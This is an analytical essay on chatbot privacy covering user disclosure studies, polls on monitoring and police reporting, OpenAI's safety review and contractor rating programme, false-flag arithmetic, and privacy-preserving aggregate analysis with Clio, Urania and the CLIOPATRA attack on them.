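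Chat logs show what people typed without relying on self-reports. *Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, analysed 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that users had made public through a sharing link. Their software found that 8% contained private data that put someone at risk, mostly identifiers and locations. The figure may be quite different for chats that were never shared, because people presumably avoid making their most intimate conversations public.

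In the longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users lose sight of privacy as a conversation deepens. The task may instead require private details late, as when a finished letter needs a name and address. Either way, users disclose these details long after they clicked through the terms of service.

Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested whether people act differently when reminded of privacy. Ten computer science students spent an hour on tasks such as drafting emails and summarising text in a simulated version of ChatGPT. The researchers had planted personal details in the material and did not say the study was about privacy. In this first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern about privacy.

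One to four days later, the students did similar tasks, but now a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing names, addresses or certain other identifiers. It highlighted the details and offered to remove them, generalise them or replace them with fake ones. The students became more aware of privacy and protected more of their details, sometimes by editing messages themselves. Since the panel always came in the second session, practice or a guess at the study's purpose may explain part of the change. Still, the result suggests that inattention explains some of the gap between concern and behaviour. The panel addresses a different risk from the one posed by safety monitoring, since deleting a name from a message does not hide the writer from a provider that knows whose account it is.

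### Polls on monitoring and police reports

The best poll on what companies ought to do was taken in Canada in March 2026, a month after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account seven months before the shooting but had not told the police. Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) reports the responses of 4,005 Canadian adults. They were asked whether, when a chatbot user discusses illegal or potentially illegal topics, companies like OpenAI should "be legally required to report this to Canadian authorities". Of the respondents, 32% said yes even if the topic was only potentially illegal, 45% said yes if it was illegal, 9% said no and 15% were unsure.

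The institute adds the first two groups together and concludes that three-quarters want companies to report users who break the law. But the larger group chose the narrower duty. A company that reads an alarming chat usually can't tell whether a court would find anything illegal in it, and talking about a crime is often legal. In the poll, 32% favoured reports based on suspicion, which are the kind a scanner can produce.

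Support for this broad duty rose with age, from 17% of men and 25% of women under 35 to 43% of men and 46% of women aged 55 and over. If Canadians resemble the Americans whom YouGov polled, the people most likely to confide in a chatbot are the least likely to support broad reporting.

*The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (El Shennawy, 2026) describes a second Canadian survey, which asked subscribers to The Logic, a business news site, about reporting suspected violence. Of those who replied, 77% supported a federal requirement to report it, although fewer than 1% "greatly" trusted technology companies to safeguard their personal information. Respondents were self-selected, and the article gives no sample size. Even so, their answers show that people can want a company to report threats while distrusting it with their data.

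Neither question mentions that a company has to monitor conversations to find anything to report. An older American poll does mention monitoring, though it is about websites and apps in general. Verasight's *A slim majority say apps should monitor users and report crime* reports 2,000 people's responses to a statement that online services should do both.

| Pollster | Respondents | Proposal | Result |
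|---|---|---|---|
| Angus Reid Institute | 4,005 Canadian adults, March 2026 | A legal duty to report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics | 32% yes, even if potentially illegal; 45% only if illegal; 9% no; 15% unsure |
| The Logic, reported by El Shennawy | Subscribers, April 2026 | A federal requirement to report suspected violence | 77% yes; 10% no; 13% unsure |
| Verasight | 2,000 Americans, September 2023 | Online services monitor behaviour and report crime | 51% agree; 49% disagree |

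Support is lowest in the poll that mentions monitoring, perhaps because respondents dislike monitoring more than they dislike reports. But the polls also differ in country, date and subject, Verasight lists no "unsure" answer, and the Canadians answered soon after a shooting. Separating these explanations would require a single poll that randomly varied the wording.

None of these pollsters asked about automated scanning of chatbot conversations, staff who read flagged chats, or alerts to a relative. They also didn't tell respondents how often a report would concern somebody harmless. General polls about worry don't show what people think of these practices either. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026), 79% of 1,454 respondents were concerned about privacy violations and 78% about harm to mental health, so both sides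 of the argument over monitoring can cite it.

### Whether monitoring makes people write less

People who know about monitoring may avoid dangerous subjects, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A provider may then fail to notice the users it hopes to protect, and those users may lose a source of help. The best-known measurements of this effect come from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents from former contractor Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

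Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism between January 2012 and August 2014. He used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one trend before an event and another after it:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $t_0$ is June 2013, and $D_t$ is 0 before that month and 1 afterwards. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the immediate jump or drop, and $\beta_3$ measures the change in the trend. Penney found that views dropped immediately and that their trend, which had been rising, began to fall. The overall decline was about 20%, according to press reports.

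In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (first circulated in 2014), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get a user into trouble with the US government. After Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about US surveillance, searches for the terms rated most risky fell by roughly 5%. Marthews and Tucker also compared these terms with harmless ones, which makes it less likely that a general change in search habits explains the fall.

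Both results are only analogies for chatbots. They record how people responded to a sudden spying scandal, when readers may have feared ending up on a watch list. Chatbot users learn about scanning, if at all, from the terms of service or a news story, and a provider that detects danger may respond with a helpline number. Someone who skips a Wikipedia article also loses little, while a person who writes to a chatbot about suicide wants a reply and may feel unable to ask anyone else. That person may be harder to deter, but deterring them would do much more harm. Researchers also can't tell from traffic figures who stopped reading or where those readers went instead.

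No published experiment seems to have tested how chatbot users change what they write when they are told that a company is monitoring their conversations. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the legal scholar Christakis (2026) argues that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some users to censor themselves and others to reveal too much because they wrongly assume their chats are confidential. This is plausible, and it means that a drop in sensitive messages after a clear notice could be partly due to users learning that their assumption was wrong.

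A few anecdotes describe how people respond to monitoring. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes one Bard user who, after seeing Google's notice that human reviewers process conversations, advised others to enter nothing private. In an essay for Tech Policy Press, a researcher recalls a study in which some participants posted less often and expressed fewer emotions once they knew that someone was monitoring their social media.

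Crisis lines are a closer comparison because their staff may send an ambulance or the police. In *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, a volunteer said that when a conversation becomes dangerous, staff start asking for a surname and address. He guessed that about 75% of texters stop replying at that point, but said he couldn't guarantee the number. Another said texters feared that the service would call the police or their school. These accounts are impressions, and some people may stop replying for other reasons, but they suggest that people willing to confide in a crisis line may still leave when staff try to identify them.

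People also turn to chatbots partly to avoid human listeners. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, 33% of survey respondents feared judgment from the people they had considered turning to, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. Human review or an alert to a relative would give these users the human listener they were trying to avoid.

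*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on who would object to crisis monitoring. It surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had looked to AI for comfort or advice. Most were already receiving care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden others. The more severe participants' clinical problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. The survey measured preferences and can't show that anyone would stop writing, but it suggests that any chilling effect could be strongest among the people crisis monitoring is meant to help. Approval from the general public, or from patients with milder problems, would not reveal this.

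The same survey also supports intervention. Participants who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more reliance on chatbots than other participants, and more replies that made harm easier. If they stay away because of monitoring, they lose comfort that many participants valued, but they avoid some replies that could have hurt them. To show that monitoring protects these users on balance, a provider would need to know how many it helps, how many stop writing, and what happens to those who stop.

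## Automated scanning and human reading of consumer chats

People who hold back because of monitoring may be reacting to software that scans their chats or to a person who might read them. Providers use both automated scanning and human reading on consumer chats, for more than one purpose. OpenAI's safety staff read ChatGPT conversations to find dangerous users, and its contractors read them to improve the chatbot's replies. Because the company and product are the same, comparing the two cases shows how much depends on the rest of the information flow, such as who reads the chats and why.

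### How OpenAI finds and reads flagged conversations

OpenAI's post on violence and other harm, *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), explains the company's safety enforcement. Detection begins with automated tools that analyse both what users write and how they behave. Some are narrow, such as hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material, and blocklists, which list forbidden items. Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, can handle previously unseen messages. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can assess a whole exchange.

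When a tool flags an account or a conversation, trained staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI says they review this much because software may pick up a signal without fully capturing what the user meant. For example, a question about poison looks different after forty messages about the plot of a detective novel. But this broader review also means that a single flag can lead staff to read far more than the message that triggered it.

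Staff can dismiss the flag, send the case for more detailed review, or conclude that the user broke the rules or may commit violence. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and users can appeal. A small number of cases go to an in-depth investigation, which can end in a report to the police.

OpenAI writes that reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. It doesn't say how many conversations they read, what share of flags are wrong, or whether it tells users about reviews that found nothing. A banned user knows that something happened and can contest it, but a user whose description of a violent marriage was flagged, read by a reviewer and cleared may never find out.

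OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. A specially trained model writes them about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or intent to harm others. Suppose a user writes on Monday that he wants to hurt his brother, and on Thursday, in a new chat, asks how quickly a certain sedative works. The question looks ordinary on its own, but with a note about Monday's message, ChatGPT can refuse to give details or try to calm the situation.

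OpenAI tested the notes on difficult cases that unfolded over several conversations. Safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them contain mistakes. OpenAI doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct the notes.

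OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. But they move information into a conversation that the user may regard as separate, which interviewees in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* disliked about chatbot memory. The best defence of the notes is that the same user gets more careful replies as a result. OpenAI doesn't say that human reviewers see the notes. If they did, a mistaken note could contribute to a ban, which this defence wouldn't cover.

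### Project Lily

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI can improve them. The report drew on leaked internal documents and prompts the contractors had received.

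A later account, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reports that contractors check whether a reply answers the question and whether it is condescending, sycophantic or full of emojis. They also mark down replies in which the chatbot pretends to be human, for instance by speaking "as a chef". They don't grade accuracy beyond obvious errors, and the project is separate from the teams that look for threats and self-harm.

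The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they read the conversations. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI warns on its filter's page that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. OpenAI acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Contractors can also see a summary of the user's stored memories, which sometimes indicates how the person has used the chatbot and where they may live. An acquaintance may be able to recognise someone from an illness, a hobby and a town, so calling these conversations "anonymised" overstates how well they protect the user's identity.

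Contractors may need to see the summary when judging a personalised reply, since it is hard to judge one without knowing something about the person. That reason would not apply to a contractor who is only counting emojis. Meta made a similar distinction when it told Fortune (2025) that it limits what its contractors see but lets them access certain personal information for personalisation projects.

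Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. According to Constantin, the company did not answer, but pointed to a help page after publication. Since at least June, before the report came out, OpenAI had stated on a help page that it may send "select portions of content" to service providers for "data annotation and safety purposes". To understand this, a user would have to find the page and know that data annotation can mean a person reading and rating their chat.

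According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are. They also allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

### What changes between the two uses

OpenAI is the sender in both cases, and the information subjects are the user and anyone the user has written about. Most of the other parameters differ.

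| | Safety enforcement | Project Lily |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find and stop dangerous or forbidden use | To improve replies |
| Recipient | Trained reviewers | Outside contractors |
| Selection | Software flags a conversation or account | No sign of danger needed |
| Identifiability | OpenAI can link the conversation to an account and ban it | No username, but personal details may remain |
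| Possible result for the user | Nothing, a ban, or a report to the police | No direct result |
| Notice | General policies, and the ban itself if there is one | General policies and a help page |

The difference in recipients may be smaller than it looks. The Korean version of OpenAI's privacy policy (2026) lists "safety monitoring services" among the vendors that may receive personal data, so an outside company may handle some safety work too. The April post doesn't specify who employs the reviewers.

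How conversations are selected matters more. Flagged conversations are the ones people would least like a stranger to read, about suicide, abuse or rage, and reviewers read them with the account in view. Lily's contractors may read about a cover letter or a marriage, but their decisions don't affect the person who wrote the conversation. Each use is therefore easier to accept in one respect and harder in another.

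Users also have more control over the second use. Tech Times UK notes that OpenAI may use consumer chats to improve its models unless the user opts out, and the opt-out presumably covers Lily. OpenAI describes no equivalent for safety scanning. Temporary or "incognito" chats don't provide one either. Christakis explains that these modes generally keep a conversation out of training but still allow some access to prevent abuse. But even the training opt-out can be lost. On at least two of the five services Christakis studied, one click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down silently overrides it for the entire conversation.

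### Whether scanning is itself a flow

A conversation has clearly reached a new recipient when a contractor reads it, but it is less clear whether any information has moved when software scans it on the provider's own servers.

One view is that scanning is only a step in providing the service, and that the privacy question arises only when a person opens the conversation. The model has to process every word to reply, and it has to detect danger to reply well, because it can't suggest a crisis line without detecting that the user is suicidal. On this view, nobody learns anything from the scan alone. Email users accept spam filters on much the same grounds.

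The other answer is that the scan creates a new flow because the provider now uses the text for its own ends. This follows from how Cheon and colleagues treat purpose. The scan also produces a flag, which the user never supplied and which may be wrong.

Under the first answer, a scan is never a flow, so a provider could search every conversation for signs of pregnancy or union organising, and contextual integrity would give no grounds for objection until somebody looked at the results. But the second answer, taken strictly, would count every internal check as a flow, including those that merely keep the service running.

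One useful way to classify an automated scan is by where its output goes. If the output only shapes the reply, the scan is part of the service, even when the reply is a refusal. If the output can send the conversation to a reviewer or count against the account, the scan begins an information flow to someone else and must be justified on the same grounds as that flow. By this test, safety summaries are part of the service as long as only ChatGPT uses them, but the classifiers that feed OpenAI's review process are part of a flow to someone else.

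How much automated scanning reveals about a person also depends on the tool. A hash match reveals only that a file is on a list, whereas a reasoning model that assesses whether someone may become violent produces something close to a written opinion of that person. It would be strange to treat that opinion as harmless just because no employee has read it.

### Why most flagged conversations could be harmless

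Scanning affects every user if it counts as an information flow, but if only human reading counts, the number affected depends on how often the scanner is wrong. OpenAI contrasts "hundreds of millions of safe interactions" with much rarer cases that need caution. When danger is rare, most of the people flagged by even a very accurate scanner are harmless.

All the figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose users have 100 million conversations in a day, and 1 in 100,000 comes from someone who intends serious violence. That makes 1,000 dangerous conversations. The classifier flags 95% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. The probability that a flagged conversation is dangerous is

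$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0094$$

Here $p$ is the share of conversations that are dangerous, $s$ is the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier flags, and $f$ is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. The reviewers would receive 950 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 8,400 hours, which is a day's work for more than a thousand people.

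A provider can set the classifier to flag fewer chats, but it will then miss more of the dangerous ones. The provider can also look for something more common than planned violence, such as any breach of its rules.

| Illustrative case | Correct flags | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Stricter classifier: flags 70% of dangerous and 0.01% of harmless conversations | 700 | about 10,000 | 6.5% |
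| Broader target: 1 in 1,000 conversations breaks a rule | 95,000 | 99,900 | 49% |

The stricter classifier flags about 90,000 fewer harmless conversations a day but misses 250 more dangerous ones. Broadening the target makes the flags look far more reliable, but only because the scanner is then used to detect something different. To interpret a provider's claim that half its flags were correct, readers would need to know what the provider was scanning for.

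These numbers are also the best argument for human review. If the provider in the first case sent every flag straight to the police, it would report about 105 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. Now suppose that reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly escalate 1% of the harmless ones. They would pass on 855 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly half of the escalated conversations would be dangerous. Reviewers would intrude on about 100,000 harmless conversations by reading them, but they would spare about 99,000 of those the worse intrusion of being reported to the police. The calculation assumes that reviewers don't tend to make the same mistakes as the classifier. This may be too optimistic, because a message that the classifier flags as threatening may also sound threatening to a person.

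False flags are more likely to fall on people who write about violence or despair for good reasons, such as crime novelists, nurses, and survivors of abuse. If the flags fell at random, someone who had three conversations a day would get about one a year. Instead, these people would suffer most of the harm from the scanner's mistakes, and an average error rate would not show it.

### What providers tell users about human readers

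Christakis compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini's interface warned users of this, telling them not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Users of the other four had to find out from the policies or help pages.

Training defaults also matter here, because companies read unflagged chats to improve their models. Christakis cites a 2025 study in which Jennifer King and colleagues examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found that all six companies train on users' chats by default, that some keep the data indefinitely, and that opt-outs vary in how visible and effective they are.

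Anthropic appears to require more agreement from users than the other providers do. Constantin reports that Anthropic uses human review to improve its models only for users who switch the setting on, and that the company says it removes account identifiers first. But Christakis, who examined five services including Anthropic's Claude, found that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default. If both are right, some of these users may simply have left the setting on, which is much weaker evidence that they agreed.

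Christakis found that providers can keep reviewed chats for up to three years after users delete them, and that safety scores may be kept for seven years. A record of how a scanner rated a message can therefore remain after the user deletes the message.

In Europe, a provider that removes users' names must still inform them. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the duty to inform people applies before any transfer and depends on the position of the company that collects the data, not on whether the recipient could identify anyone. Constantin concludes that OpenAI owed users this information when it collected their conversations. However, the ruling was not about OpenAI and leaves room to argue over whether a help page is enough.

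Gemini's warning is the clearest of the five, but it puts the burden on the user. Christakis argues that telling people not to share sensitive information is not enough when the product's design keeps encouraging them to share it. He proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training, no advertising and as little human review as possible. He also suggests that, where feasible, providers notify users when a conversation goes to a reviewer, or give them a log of who has had access.

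Telling users immediately that a reviewer has read their chat could tip off someone who is planning an attack. This is a good reason to delay the notice while a case is open, but not to withhold it after the reviewer has dismissed the flag. In the illustrative example, notifying everyone whose flag was dismissed would mean telling about 99,000 people a day that a stranger had read their chat, which might frighten some of them away from the service. But they would be frightened by something that had really happened, and a log they could check when they wished would be gentler than a message.

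### Judging the two uses

Both uses depart from the baseline that Cheon and colleagues chose, since neither produces the reply the user asked for. Comparing them with older settings gives a more mixed result. Companies often tell callers that they may record calls for training, which is a fair precedent for Lily except that callers hear this before they start talking. Crisis lines are a precedent for safety review, but people who contact one know that a person is listening.

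Users' stated views slightly favour safety enforcement. Most Canadians in the Angus Reid poll wanted companies to report at least illegal conduct, which usually requires somebody to read the conversation first. Patients interviewed about therapy apps expected a person to step in when a life was at risk. But in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, the people with the most severe problems were the least willing to have a chatbot escalate a crisis. Lily resembles the sharing that Tran and colleagues tested. Participants on average found that sharing inappropriate even with notice and anonymisation, and Lily offers only weak forms of both. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

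Safety monitoring and rating by contractors differ most in whether the provider could ask users for consent first. Someone planning violence would refuse, so a safety system that relied on consent would miss the people it is meant to find. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so OpenAI could have contractors read chats only from users who agree and still have plenty of chats to rate.

OpenAI's best reply would be that volunteers are not typical, since people who know that a stranger will read their chat may leave out the confessions in which flattery from a chatbot does the most damage. This matters because several lawsuits blame an overly sycophantic ChatGPT model in part for users' suicides, and Lily's contractors are there partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. But OpenAI could ask for permission after a conversation has ended, when the user has already written freely and knows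 what is in it. It could also leave out the memory summary unless the task requires it. Lily's purpose is defensible, but OpenAI has not shown that it needs to give users so little notice.

Safety enforcement has the stronger purpose and the heavier consequences, so it needs better evidence. OpenAI's April post provides some of the disclosure that Cheon and colleagues require. It describes the kinds of tools used, what reviewers see and what they can decide, but not how many conversations reviewers read, how many they dismiss, or how often appeals succeed. OpenAI could publish all three numbers without exposing any user.

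## Studying conversations in aggregate without reading them

A count of dismissed flags exposes nobody, and providers can learn much more than counts without any employee opening a conversation. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose, which sorts up to millions of conversations into groups, each with a description (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). In a research run, a model reads the conversations and people see only the groups. The run still creates a new information flow, because its output goes to analysts rather than into the user's reply.

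### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose Dana, a bookkeeper at a dental practice on Harbour Street, tells Claude that her husband Tom has gambled away most of their savings and asks how to move her wages into an account he can't reach. The conversation and its results are invented, but the steps are the ones Clio uses.

| Step | What Clio does | What is left of Dana's conversation |
|---|---|---|
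| Summary | A small model states what the user wants, under instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details | "Separate the user's money from a partner who gambles" |
| Grouping | Software converts the summary into numbers that represent its meaning and puts it with similar ones | Membership of a group of 400 conversations |
| Size check | Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts | The same, or nothing if the group is too small |
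| Description | A larger model reads a sample of the group's summaries and writes a title and two sentences | "Protect personal finances during relationship problems" |
| Audit | A model removes groups whose descriptions contain private information | The same title |
| Hierarchy | A model sorts the groups under broader headings | One conversation among thousands under "Give personal finance advice" |

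An analyst sees the title, the description, the size of the group and perhaps the share of conversations in each language. These leave out Dana's name, her job, the gambling and any mention of Tom, who is also an information subject and may never have used Claude. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include details that identify a 15-person business, so details that identify the dental practice would count too.

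Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $49. In the earlier illustration, people needed about 8,400 hours to read that many. Clio spares users from having people read their conversations, but it also lets an analyst examine everyone's conversations to answer a new question at almost no cost.

### Testing the privacy and the accuracy

To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model score text from a sample of 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify an individual, and 3, the lowest score they accept, means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The scoring model had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained fictional private details.

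Group descriptions may still leak private information, even though the test found no leaks. If each group contains 100 conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, 5,000 conversations make only about 50 groups. Finding no leaks among 50 groups is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The scorer is also a model much like the ones it checks, so they may all miss the same clues. For example, a neighbour might recognise Dana from the combination of her age, her trade and her husband's habit, though each detail looks harmless alone.

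To test Clio's accuracy, its developers generated 19,476 chats in 15 languages on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on generated chats about harmful subjects. The developers think this was partly because the model was evasive when writing and summarising such material.

Staff also read 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as possibly harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary tended to keep the more harmful request and omit others. These omissions matter little for a chart of popular uses, but they could make a user look worse in a safety investigation. About 3% of conversations in a separate check did not clearly belong in the group where Clio had put them.

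### New recipients and an outside attack

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, began as an internal tool. In spring 2026 the company let outside researchers design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups received only descriptions and tallies, which staff had checked first, and Anthropic then published the same data.

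The information type changed along with the recipient. The 2024 paper mostly reported what tasks people brought to Claude, whereas the Oxford group asked how people felt while using it. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that its accuracy figures cover topics, not users' emotions or the model's behaviour. It adds that Clio tends to overstate harm, partly because its prompts favour group names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", so the size of a group with an alarming name is poor evidence of how common a problem is.

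Anthropic also tells people who take part in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with summaries of their own Claude usage. This brings the summaries closer to describing individuals, although these people volunteered for a study.

Before publishing the pilot data, Anthropic gave researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from it. They identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases in its description. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

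The Imperial team worked only from the published results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) assumed a stronger attacker, who knows a few facts about someone and can add conversations to the data. They tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real public chats, and recovered the diagnosis from a substantial share of the medical ones. Clio's automated audit missed the leaks. The attack still worked on larger collections, but much less often.

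Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, in part because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that the audit did not account for this. The danger to Dana from a stranger is probably tiny, but her protection depends on how hard somebody tries, because Clio sets no limit on what its output can reveal.

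### A mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy does set such a limit. It applies to an analysis $M$ that includes some deliberate randomness. Take two collections of conversations, $x$ and $x'$, that are identical except that one contains a single extra conversation. The analysis is differentially private if, for every set of possible results $E$,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

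The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ allows a small additional change. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.04 and $\delta$ is 0, including Dana's conversation can make a result at most about 4% more likely. An attacker who thought there was a 50% chance that her conversation was in the data could become at most 51% sure. If $\varepsilon$ is 5, including her conversation can make a result up to about 148 times as likely, and in the worst case the attacker could become 99% sure. These limits hold whatever the attacker already knows, even if the attacker planted conversations in the data.

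*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that works like Clio but meets this definition. The system adds random noise when it locates the groups and when it measures their sizes. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the system counts the keywords, again with noise. The model that writes a group's description sees only the keywords with the highest noisy counts. Dana's conversation might add one to the counts for "finance" and "relationships", but none of her sentences could reach the description.

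This protection makes the results less useful. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's output. At the weakest privacy setting, where the values of $\varepsilon$ add up to 17, Urania covered 72% of the topics with about 3,700 groups. At the strongest, where they add up to 5, it covered 8% with about 300 groups. Urania placed a conversation about whether the assistant speaks Russian under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

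An AI evaluator nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions in 62–70% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more bothered by the missing detail than the AI was. When the evaluator scored each system separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

They also tested whether the output gave away the presence of one sensitive conversation among 100. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing, a simple detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio-like system. With only 200 runs, a gap that small could easily be chance, so the case for Urania rests on the proof. Annamalai and colleagues' attack offers better experimental support, since Urania resisted it better than Clio did, even with $\varepsilon$ set very high. (One of them, Peter Kairouz, also worked on Urania.)

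Differential privacy seems to remove less detail when there is more data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), Google applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations with a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.04. The resulting groups were still specific, such as playful edits that make people bald. Google drew the conversations at random from a larger pool, which presumably helped, because any given conversation was unlikely to be in the sample and so had little influence on the results. The noise still prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different kinds of request.

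The guarantee covers one conversation, while a person may have many. For someone with 50 conversations in the pool, the factor at $\varepsilon = 0.04$ rises from 1.04 to

$$e^{50 \times 0.04} = e^{2} \approx 7.4$$

Liu and colleagues leave a guarantee for each user as an open problem.

### Notice without consent, and harm to groups

Participants in Tran and colleagues' study approved more of sharing that was anonymised and stripped of identifying details, and Clio's research runs have both safeguards. But the runs rely on notice through Anthropic's privacy policy, which permits aggregate analysis, and a help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, which explains the analysis to users who find the page.

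Users in the pilot could have been asked for permission. METR's sample came only from Claude Code users who had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models. That opt-in is closer to agreeing to outside research than notice is, though it is not quite the same. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the Stanford and Oxford samples.

The argument against asking users' permission is that nobody can pick out an individual, the public learns how people use AI, and volunteers might differ from other users. This is persuasive for a count of coding requests but less so for a study of people's feelings, because more people might refuse if asked, and a provider that doesn't ask won't find out whether they would.

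Neither aggregation nor consent protects people from what others conclude about a group they belong to. Suppose a study found that people who ask about a partner's gambling often hide money. A divorce lawyer could use that finding against Dana even if she had never opened Claude. Differential privacy would not help, since it only ensures that the study would be nearly as likely to produce the same finding without her conversation.

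Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and in 2024 they did not let Clio analyse conversations by geography. Tucker-Ray and colleagues did rank countries by how often users asked for certain image edits. Ranking countries by requests for lighting edits is harmless, but the same method could rank them by requests for something shameful. Anthropic's 2026 privacy standard counts a revelation about one recognisable congregation as a harm, but it treats patterns among large groups as legitimate research and leaves concerns about them to be addressed when each study is approved. The approval process is therefore important, because a finding can stigmatise a group even when the group is too large for it to expose any member.

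### From a group back to an account

Anthropic also uses Clio for safety, but with much less privacy protection. This version has no minimum group sizes or privacy audit, and it can link results to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff may see them. Anthropic tells users about this "different version" on its help page.

Aggregate analysis can help correct the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared the average rating in each group with how often the classifiers flagged it. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the exceptions pointed to possible errors. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with a résumé, programming questions related to security, and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.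 They often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group involving unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

The model's ratings can be wrong, but they correlated well with human ratings (0.84) on the 200 conversations that staff read. Corrections like these can spare harmless users a human review without anyone needing to know whose résumé it was.

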